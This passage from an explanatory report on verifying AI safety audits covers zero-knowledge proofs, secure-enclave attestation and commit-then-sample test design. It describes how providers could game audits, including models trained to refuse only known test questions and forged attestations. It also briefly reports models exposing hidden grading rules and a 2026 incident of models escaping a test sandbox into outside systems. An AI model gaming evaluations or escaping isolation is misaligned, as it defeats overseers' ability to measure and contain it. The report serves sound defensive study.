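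The designers calculated these times by measuring the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right size, and adding up the results. Some of the lookup figures are estimates from measurements at other sizes. The designers did not time a complete proof, which could well take longer. The graphics processor (GPU) also has to be free, since sharing it with other users made the work up to 70 times slower.

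At 131 seconds per prompt, one prover would take about 15 days to prove a test with 10,000 prompts of 512 tokens. This extrapolation assumes that the provider proves the prompts one after another and gains nothing from batching. The 2,000 requests in the 1% example would take about three days if each request and its answer fit into 512 tokens. Because each prompt has its own proof, the provider could split the work, and fifteen provers would finish the larger test in about a day.

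### How the cost fell

In 2024, proofs of this kind were practical only for small models, such as those South and colleagues used. ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, took 328 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, according to figures collected in *zkLLMPoT*. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, a big advance that same year, took roughly 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model on 2,048 tokens.

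Solberg compares systems by their proving time per weight per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Date | Size of model | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | 30.2 | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | October 2026 | 13 billion | About 20, for the main operations | Yes |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 0.56, counting only the weights in use | Yes |
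| Sable | November 2026 | 32 billion | 0.48–0.75 | No |

The zkLLMPoT figure is calculated from its 131 seconds for 512 tokens. It is close to zkLLM's because zkLLMPoT, the newer system, reuses zkLLM's routines for arithmetic with very large primes. FlashProve and Sable use much smaller primes and build their commitments from hashes, which suits modern chips better. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware and text lengths, but those differences are too small to account for a drop of 40 times or more.

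Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare developed FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to show that a particular model produced a particular response, but an auditor could use the same kind of proof for answers to test questions. The team tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta that sends each token through only a small part of its weights. Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens on a single H100, a common data-centre GPU.

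That average depends on batching. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second when the prover handles 24 requests together and 17 when it handles one. A test set suits batching because all the questions are available at once and nobody is waiting for an individual proof. If FlashProve's rate carried over to a 13-billion-weight model and 512-token prompts, the 10,000-prompt test would take about ten hours instead of 15 days.

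Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times in GPU time, or 94 times when the baseline is a heavily loaded server. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. This overhead is much more practical for a test that a provider runs once per model than for every customer's request.

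Sable has a similar overhead, at 41 to 50 times the computation needed to run the model. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-weight model. The 10,000-prompt test contains about 5 million tokens, so proving its result would cost roughly $80 at that rate, if short prompts can be batched efficiently.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a few facts about the weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a reader could work out all the weights. An auditor that ran the 10,000-prompt test twice, with a separate proof for each prompt, would have enough proofs to reconstruct the model. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but the provider has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests.

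The two systems also differ in how much of an answer they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices the model made and the point where it stopped. Solberg notes that FlashProve would accept a truncated answer as complete, so in a safety test a provider could cut off a reply just before the harmful part and still have a valid proof.

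*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent proposal, aims to eliminate the whole-number copy. The provider would keep its usual number formats and prove that each operation rounded within set limits. In trials on five models, covering nearly 4 million blocks and rows, no honest calculation fell outside these limits. This is encouraging for completeness, but soundness also requires the limits to be tight enough that a cheat cannot use the permitted rounding errors to change an answer.

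### Whether the proof system itself is sound

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that flaws in proof systems have let false statements pass verification. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs a reason to trust the proof system behind it, and the newest systems offer more than a written argument.

FlashProve's designers proved its completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which the soundness proof covers directly. The fast verifier that people would normally use is a separate C++ program, and it agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean proofs and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so people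 still have to compare them.

The program that produces the proofs has no such formal backing. A bug in it is more dangerous to the provider than to the auditor. The program must apply the random masks correctly to keep the provider's weights secret, whereas a sound verifier rejects a false proof however it was made.

Solberg tests Sable by trying to cheat it. The test suite corrupts each message in a proof in turn, swaps in different weights, and forges numbers that would pass if the bounds that prevent wrapping were missing. The verifier rejected all of these attempts. Such tests catch known types of mistake, while the Lean proofs rule out whole classes of mistakes.

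### Proofs about training

Unlike a proof of a test result, a proof of training shows where the weights came from. It shows that a committed model results from running a stated training method on committed data, which would let an auditor confirm, for example, that a provider had left certain material out of the training data.

Proving how a model was trained takes far more computation than proving a test result. To test a model, the provider runs it forwards once over each text. Each training step also includes a backward pass, which works out how every weight should change, and an update to the weights. The provider has to prove all of this for every step in a long training run. Because the weights change at each step, the proof also has to cover a long series of models instead of one.

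*zkLLMPoT* reports the running times of earlier systems. Kaizen, from 2024, takes 882 seconds per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Confidential-DPproof, which shows that training stayed within a privacy limit, took about 100 hours for a simple statistical model with 41,000 weights, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

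Faster proofs of ordinary runs do not make it practical to prove the training of a large model. If proving a training run had FlashProve's roughly 70-fold overhead, a provider that trained a model for a month would need almost six years on the same machines to prove it. This rough extrapolation is probably optimistic, since nobody has shown that the backward pass can be proved with as little overhead.

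zkLLMPoT avoids the problem by proving only how the finished model performs. Despite "proof of training" in the paper's title, the certificate does not show which data or method the provider used, so a provider that had trained on forbidden data could pass just as easily. The certificate can show that the model does better on the auditor's texts than an earlier committed version, which is some evidence that training had the claimed effect.

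### Tests that are hard to prove

Many of the most important tests for dangerous abilities have a model work as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The length of these tasks is one obstacle to proving the results. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. The longest text in Solberg's tests is 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds to prove and used three quarters of the GPU's memory. About half of that time went on attention. By extrapolation, a run 16 times as long would take about 15 hours if the memory problem could be solved, and the provider would have to prove many such runs to get a failure rate.

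Test results are harder to prove when the model uses tools. The provider can prove that the model issued a certain command after reading a certain web page, but not that the page was genuine or that the command did what the record shows. A dishonest provider could feed the model false error messages until it stopped, then prove that it had failed the task. To rule this out, the tools would have to run under the auditor's control or produce their own signed records.

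Grading is also difficult to prove, because whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon is a judgement that no equation defines. When the grader is another AI model, the provider can in principle prove the grader's run as well, but this takes extra computation because a second model has to read every answer. When the grader is a person, the proof can cover only the answers. The auditor can receive the answers with a proof that the committed model wrote them, grade them, and sign the result. This reveals the answers to the auditor and again requires trust in a person's judgement, but the provider still cannot swap in answers from a safer model.

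These proofs also cannot keep test questions secret from the provider. In *zkLLMPoT*, the texts are public inputs that both sides see. A different design could hide the questions from the public, but the provider would still need them because it has the weights and must run the model. The auditor then has to write new questions for the provider's next model. The auditor may also be unwilling to share questions about weapons.

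Cryptographic methods can compute on data that the computer's owner cannot read, either by keeping it encrypted throughout or by splitting the work between several parties. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both approaches add significant overhead. *NanoZK* points out that they hide the input but don't guarantee to outsiders that the claimed model ran, so they would not replace the proof. An auditor with secret questions and a provider with secret weights would need both a way to hide the input and a proof, and each already takes a lot of computation for a large model.

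## Running the test inside secure hardware

An auditor with secret questions and a provider with secret weights can run a test inside a secure enclave, a part of a chip that runs code shielded from the machine's owner. Each side sends its secrets in encrypted form, and only the result comes out. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the hardware and whoever has physical control of it.

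### How outsiders know what is running

The maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts all of the enclave's memory with it, so the machine's owner should see only scrambled data.

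Outsiders also need to know which program is inside the enclave, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can check. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip then signs the hashes, producing a signed message called an attestation. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just created, so only that enclave can read data encrypted with the key. It also includes a random number from the person checking, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

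A hash shows only that the enclave runs some fixed program. To find out which one, an outsider has to build the program from public source code and get the same hash. The program also has to be trustworthy. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the attestation. Enclave software therefore leaves out remote login and keyboard and screen access, and limits what programs can send out.

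Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and type in their balances. The enclave outputs which of them is richer, deletes everything and shuts down.

An AI test is harder because the code may be secret too. A provider's software for running its model can contain trade secrets, so the auditor can't read it to check that it won't copy the questions. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

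### The three steps of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that runs from preparing the model to serving its users. The auditor first agrees with a regulator on the test code and audit set, neither of which the provider sees.

An optional first step prepares the model. An enclave boots from a public image, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation. The provider checks the attestation and uploads the encrypted model, *M*. The enclave makes a compressed copy, *M*_q, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and returns it to the provider. It also publishes a signed record with the hashes of both versions. The record shows that *M*_q came from *M*, but not that the two behave alike.

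The audit takes place in a fresh enclave. The provider uploads *M*_q, and the auditor uploads the test code and the audit set. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that keeps either side's code from tampering with the hashing and signing. The test produces a single overall result *R*, such as a percentage, and the chip signs a record that ties together

(boot image, H(*M*_q), H(test code and audit set), *R*),

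where H is the hash. The enclave publishes this record in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can quietly edit, and shuts down.

In the last step, a new enclave downloads the signed records, and the provider uploads its model. If the model's hash does not match the records, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, a user can send an encrypted prompt and receive an answer with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer could show this record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Each session starts with empty memory, so nothing carries over from one user to the next.

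Publishing only one number also limits theft of the model's weights. A dishonest auditor could write test code that copies weights into its result, but a percentage can hold only a few digits of them.

The protocol is weaker against somebody who blocks a result. Schnabl and colleagues leave denial-of-service attacks out of scope, so a provider that runs the host machine could cut the connection before a bad score gets out, then ask for another run. The auditor would notice, because it would have to upload the audit set again, but someone reading the log would see only the run that passed.

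### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon offers on its rented servers. These enclaves have limited memory and use ordinary processors (CPUs), which are slow at running language models, so the team tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

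| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | GPU, full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for a plain CPU ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that 48-fold difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the team had to rent an eight-core server to give the enclave four cores.

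The toxicity scores varied across the three CPU runs, even though all three used the same compressed model and settings. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. With a threshold of 2%, the enclave run would have failed and the other two would have passed. An attestation shows that a particular run produced a particular score, but another run might fall on the other side of the threshold.

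### Enclaves on GPUs

Newer GPUs have largely removed the speed problem. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves, and Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on it. The loss shrank as they gave the GPU more requests at once and longer inputs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same jobs on the newer B200 chip with the protection on and off. It doesn't test whether the protection works. Turning the protection on reduced the speed of a 229-billion-weight model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, and reduced training speed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which specialises in this technology.

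The loss is small because the protection hardly slows the calculations inside the GPU. The extra time is spent encrypting data sent between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs. Each instruction from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one synthetic test, each step of generating text needed 181 instructions, and sending them one at a time made the step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%. Standard software that does not bundle instructions can lose 30–40%, so an auditor who measures a loss that large probably has a configuration problem.

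In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPU enclaves could not span several GPUs, which ruled out large models. Asad and Grunseid's largest model had 397 billion weights spread over eight GPUs in one machine. Trask and colleagues expect that models with trillions of weights will need enclaves that span many machines, which nobody has yet used for an audit.

### Trials with real organisations

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other people's private data, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent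 the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

In August 2026, Google announced the first trial with real secrets (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave with a single H100 on its own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

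The main aim was to keep test questions out of future training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. A provider that promises not to record an auditor's questions could still do so by accident, and the enclave gives much better protection against that.

This setup gives less protection against a dishonest provider, because of shortcomings that Trask and colleagues themselves list. Some of Google's code for running the model stayed proprietary, so the checking tool could not approve it, and AVERI accepted the setup knowing that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

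The audited company therefore supplied the model, the machine and the machine's attestation service. Someone who distrusted Google would have little more reason to trust the attestation than to trust Google. The trial is better evidence that a large company will let its engineers and lawyers put a commercial model through this process than that the attestation would convince someone who distrusts the company. AVERI staff graded the decrypted answers outside the enclave. The technical report does not give the model's scores.

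The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data.

### Who holds the machine

Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the chip's maker, which controls the signing keys and writes firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. They also have to trust the enclave's software, because a flaw in any layer can expose the secrets or change the result. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the machine's operator and the chip's maker to collude, which most customers would consider unlikely.

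*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, undermines that argument. The researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. With such a key, they could forge attestations for programs that were not running in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work unprotected. A machine's operator can therefore cheat without the manufacturer's help. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

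Neither Intel nor AMD, whose enclaves were also affected, treated this as a flaw to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix, saying the company's enclaves were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel cannot correct the weakness in current processors with an update. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to the "out of scope" defence, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to guard against.

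The makers' position is defensible for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud, because the cloud operator guards the building and has little to gain from breaking into its own machines. An AI provider audited on its own machines has both access to them and a motive to break into them. It could forge an attestation for a test that never took place, or read the auditor's questions and train on them. If a provider is willing to do this, an attestation from its own data centre is little better as evidence than its own statement that it ran the test properly.

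Moving the test to another building does not by itself prevent forgery, because a key from one genuine machine can sign forged attestations on any other. A provider could buy a server, extract its key and falsely claim that the test ran at a trusted site. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the chip is in a secure location, or accepting only specific chips known to be in one.

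The provider also has reason to worry about where the machine is. If the auditor holds it, the weights are at risk, just as the questions are at risk when the provider holds it. The obvious compromise is a cloud company with no stake in the result, but many large cloud companies develop AI models or invest in companies that do.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. This makes forgery harder but theft easier. Suppose there are three kinds of enclave, each with an independent 5% chance that somebody has secretly broken it. If a reader requires matching results from all three, a forger must have broken every one, which has a probability of 0.0125%. A thief needs to have broken only one, which has a probability of about 14%.

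Physical security does not prevent every attack either. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious host forge attestations from AMD enclaves using software alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before regulators or treaty bodies can rely on them.

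### Enclaves compared with proofs

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours cryptographic proofs because anyone can check them without trusting hardware, but acknowledges that enclaves are fast and proofs take a lot of computation.

| | GPU enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | About 1–8% when well configured | About 72 times the cost of running the model, for FlashProve |
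| Model tested | The model in its usual number format | Usually a whole-number copy |
| Are the questions hidden from the provider? | Yes, while the enclave holds | No |
| Long tasks and AI graders | Can run inside at little extra cost | Need much more proving work |
| Whom or what to trust | The chip's maker, the enclave's software and whoever holds the machine | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |

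The enclave's price advantage over proofs depends on having a GPU. Without one, the Nitro prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, more than the newest proofs. Sable's price works out to about $1.56 for the same number of tokens on a model four times as large, although Sable does not hide the weights. A GPU enclave would run the 10,000-prompt test in less than ten minutes, plus the time to start the enclave and load the model, while FlashProve might take about ten hours.

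Enclaves are also better suited to the tests that are hardest to prove. An agent can work for hours inside one, along with its command line and files, and the attestation covers the programs that produced the whole record. Tasks that need the live internet are still a problem, because an open connection could leak the secrets and, as with proofs, a web page might be fake.

Proofs are more reliable than attestations when the provider may be dishonest and has physical possession of the machine. If the proof system is sound, the provider cannot prove a false score even by taking its own hardware apart. Proofs also stay reliable longer. If somebody steals a chip's signing key, every attestation signed with it becomes doubtful, except those that a public log shows to be older than the theft.

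A provider could generate a zero-knowledge proof inside an enclave. Someone who broke into the enclave could steal the questions or the weights but could not make a false score pass verification. The test would still require all the computation that the proof needs, so this combination makes most sense for a short test with secret questions and a provider that the auditor has strong reason to distrust.

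## Why the model must be fixed before the test is chosen

Zero-knowledge proofs and attestations can show that a model got a certain score on an audit set, but not that the provider built the model without knowing the questions. A provider that knows the questions in advance can prepare a model that behaves well on them and badly on others, then obtain a valid certificate for it.

Let *h* be the model and *S* the audit set, and let *f*(*h*, *S*) = 1 if the model passes on *S*. For the 1% claim, the model passes if it complies with at most 1% of the requests in *S*.

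A proof establishes this for one particular *S*, but the auditor cares about requests that nobody has sent yet. Suppose these come from a source *D*, such as all the requests for help making illegal drugs that users might send. Let ℓ(*h*) be the share of requests from *D* with which the model would comply. The auditor wants to know whether

*F*(*h*) = 1, which means that ℓ(*h*) ≤ 0.01.

A pass on *S* is good evidence for *F* if the auditor drew *S* at random from *D*, independently of the model, but almost no evidence if the provider built the model to pass *S*. In the extreme case, a model could memorise the 2,000 requests in *S*, refuse those, and help with all the others. Its measured failure rate would be 0%, and its true failure rate close to 100%.

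Evaluators who don't use cryptography have the same problem. In a report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions (generalized accuracy). They warn that the two can differ meaningfully.

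### A valid certificate for a bad model

Luck and colleagues measured how large a gap a dishonest provider could create between a model's results on the audit set and its results on fresh data. They used six public tabular datasets on subjects such as employment, income, credit and crime. They set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data and used 1,000 rows as the audit set (500 for the smallest dataset). Acting as the provider, they then chose training data with the audit set in mind. Most of their models were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about a row, such as whether the person is over 40.

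A provider that knew the audit set could certify a model as over 99% accurate when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same source. This still worked when the provider knew only a small part of the audit set. In fairness audits on three datasets, the models gave men and women positive decisions at almost equal rates, but on fresh data the gap between those rates was close to its maximum. In an experiment based on an insurer that profits from denying claims, the denial rate looked normal in the audit and approached 100% outside it.

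An extra proof that the provider had trained the model correctly would not have exposed this, because the training followed the standard procedure and the deception was in the data. An auditor might instead ask for a statistical comparison of the training data with the audit set, whose result the provider can also prove without revealing the data. Luck and colleagues tried two common tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread. Neither caught the forged data, which on average resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. They also proved that a provider can always get past the first test and a broad family of similar ones. They think other statistical tests are unlikely to do better, but they have not ruled it out.

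The results for neural networks are preliminary and much weaker. Over ten runs on the employment data, networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data. That gap is large enough to mislead an auditor, but these networks would have failed an audit with a 95% threshold. None of the experiments used a language model, so they don't show how well the same deception would work on the models that most safety certificates would cover.

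### Leaked tests and language models

Evidence from leaked benchmarks shows that language models learn test questions, often without anyone planning it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after release, which makes it hard for even a careful developer to keep them out of its training data.

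OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, explains why the company stopped using a popular test in which models fix real software bugs. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage directly in four public base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its correct answer.

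| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% leaked | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% leaked | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 85.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 68.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It can also be too lenient, because the method misses any question that a model has memorised but doesn't write out.

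Hiding how a test is graded may not help either. Qin and colleagues gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a recent Chinese model, 63 tasks without including the grading rules in its instructions. An automatic judge found that the model stated a hidden grading rule while working on nine of the tasks, and that its predecessor did so on one.

All these benchmarks test ability, so developers want high scores on them. A provider that has the questions for a safety test can train its model to refuse exactly those requests. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the provider can train the model to get those questions wrong.

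### Nine published schemes

The simplest defence is to make the provider commit to its model before it sees the audit set. Luck and colleagues checked whether nine published certification schemes do this, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are open to manipulation as designed. The other three aren't described in enough detail to tell, but their designers suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance.

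The researchers did not break the cryptography in any of these schemes. The proofs are sound, but they establish a weaker statement than the one an auditor needs.

Of the three schemes that held up, the one Kang and colleagues proposed in 2022 requires the provider to fix its model before it sees the test. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The customer then reveals the test, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot or will not prove the promised accuracy. The newer zkLLMPoT also has the provider commit first. The other two schemes that held up, FairProof and OATH, check fairness on the inputs that real customers send, so they don't depend on a test set prepared in advance. All three offer guarantees only for the data they check.

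### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues turn the right order into a general recipe with a proven guarantee.

1. The provider commits to the model *h* and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws *n* fresh test items at random from the source *D* and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on those items.

A test can fail a good model or pass a bad one by chance, depending on which questions are drawn. The theorem states that if both mistakes are rare for every fixed model, they are equally rare for the whole procedure, apart from the tiny chance that somebody breaks the proof system or the commitment. This holds even if the provider invented all its training data or set the weights by hand, as long as it fixed the model before anyone knew the questions.

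For a language model, the provider also has to fix the standing instructions, or it could rewrite them to suit the questions. If the provider controls the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, it can run the test many times and prove only the run with the best score. The auditor therefore has to supply those numbers, or the provider has to commit to them before the test is chosen.

### What a pass guarantees

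A random sample never matches its source exactly, so the procedure needs some slack, written δ. Let *t* be the failure rate that the provider promises not to exceed. The auditor passes the model if its measured failure rate is at most *t* + δ. The chance that the measured rate misses the true rate by δ or more is at most

2 · exp(−2*n*δ²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. It applies here only because the model was fixed before the draw.

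If *t* = 1%, δ = 2% and *n* = 10,000, then 2*n*δ² = 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and 2 · exp(−8) is about 0.0007. A model passes if its measured failure rate is at most 3%, so a model with a true rate of 1% or less passes with at least 99.93% probability. Since the measured rate could be as much as 2 points too low, the auditor can conclude only that the true rate of a model that passes is at most 5%. A model with a true rate above 5% has at most a 0.07% chance of passing.

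So a certificate for a 1% claim guarantees a limit of 5%. Halving δ tightens the guarantee but takes four times as many requests to keep the same error probability, because δ is squared in the formula. The last two columns extend the earlier rough estimates of proving time, for 512-token prompts and a 13-billion-weight model on one prover.

| δ | Requests | Passes if measured rate is at most | Guaranteed limit on true rate | Proving time, zkLLMPoT | Proving time, FlashProve |
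|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 3% | 5% | 15 days | 10 hours |
| 1% | 40,000 | 2% | 3% | 2 months | 40 hours |
| 0.5% | 160,000 | 1.5% | 2% | 8 months | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 1.1% | 1.2% | 17 years | 5–6 months |

The 2,000 requests in the original example are too few for this formula to be useful. With δ = 2%, the error bound is 40%.

An auditor can get a much tighter bound than the formula gives. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including 50%, where samples vary most. Samples vary much less when failures are rare. Using an exact calculation for 10,000 requests, with the same 0.07% limit on both kinds of mistake, the auditor can set the pass mark at 133 failures, or 1.33%. A pass then rules out a true rate above about 1.75%, instead of 5%, which is respectable for a 1% claim and requires no extra proving.

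Either way, the guarantee covers only the average over requests from *D*, not the severity of rare failures or the model's behavior on requests that *D* would never produce.

### Fresh questions and where they come from

The provider sees the questions during an audit, so its next audit needs new ones. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if the test set is public, or if it is reused and the provider has already seen most of it. They suggest collecting new data regularly, using further cryptography to hide the questions during the test, or continuously checking the model on what real users send. A secure enclave can also hide the questions, as long as nobody breaks into it.

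New test questions are expensive when experts have to write them. An insurer receives ten thousand claims in the ordinary course of business, but few people are qualified to write ten thousand original, realistic requests for help with a biological weapon.

The auditor and the provider also have to agree on the source, *D*. The choice is fairly obvious for insurance claims, but harmful requests have no natural population. Somebody has to decide how many come from curious teenagers and how many from trained chemists, and the failure rate depends on that mix. The source must also be secret or too large to memorise. If the auditor draws from a known pool of 50,000 requests, the provider can train on the whole pool before it commits. The theorem still holds, but the certificate then covers only the model's behaviour on those 50,000 requests.

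Auditors can only partly solve this problem by generating new requests from a template. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) identify five ways in which a test can be compromised, and argue that keeping the test private prevents only one of them, where the questions end up in the training data. A model may also have learned the documents the questions came from, or events that have since settled the answers. It may know the pattern of the questions so well that it gets new ones right without the ability the test is meant to measure. To check for this last problem, they recommend changing names, numbers and irrelevant details in the questions and reporting how much the score changes.

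Qin and colleagues reran an experiment of this kind on 89 programming tasks. When the requirements or the starting code changed slightly, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of the drop could be because the altered tasks were harder.

The fifth route works even if the provider fixes the model first. A model with tools can find the answers during the test, on the web or in files left in the test environment. A dishonest provider that has just received the questions could put the answers there. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the test from the network and reading the record of what the model did. They cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

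NIST (2026) is trying a different arrangement, in which it acts as a neutral third party. Under its AI Technology Evaluation programme, data owners submit unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. Auditors can use the questions for longer because developers never see them, but developers have to trust a government agency with their models. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, so even a test with secret questions leaves a gap between *f* and *F* when it covers only a few tasks.

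Some researchers hope to avoid the need for fresh tests. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* aims to certify that a model will do well on new data by proving a mathematical property of the model in relation to its training data. It assumes that someone has authenticated the training data, so that the provider can't forge or replace it. This rules out the deception Luck and colleagues demonstrated, but an outsider would need some way to check that the assumption holds.

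Certificates about training data need that data to be authenticated in any case. Luck and colleagues also defeated a scheme for certifying differential privacy. They didn't need to know any audit data, because the provider in that scheme chooses the data that the proof is about. They suggest that each person could sign their own record to prevent a provider from tampering with the collection, but leave the design of such a system to future work.

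### Repeated attempts

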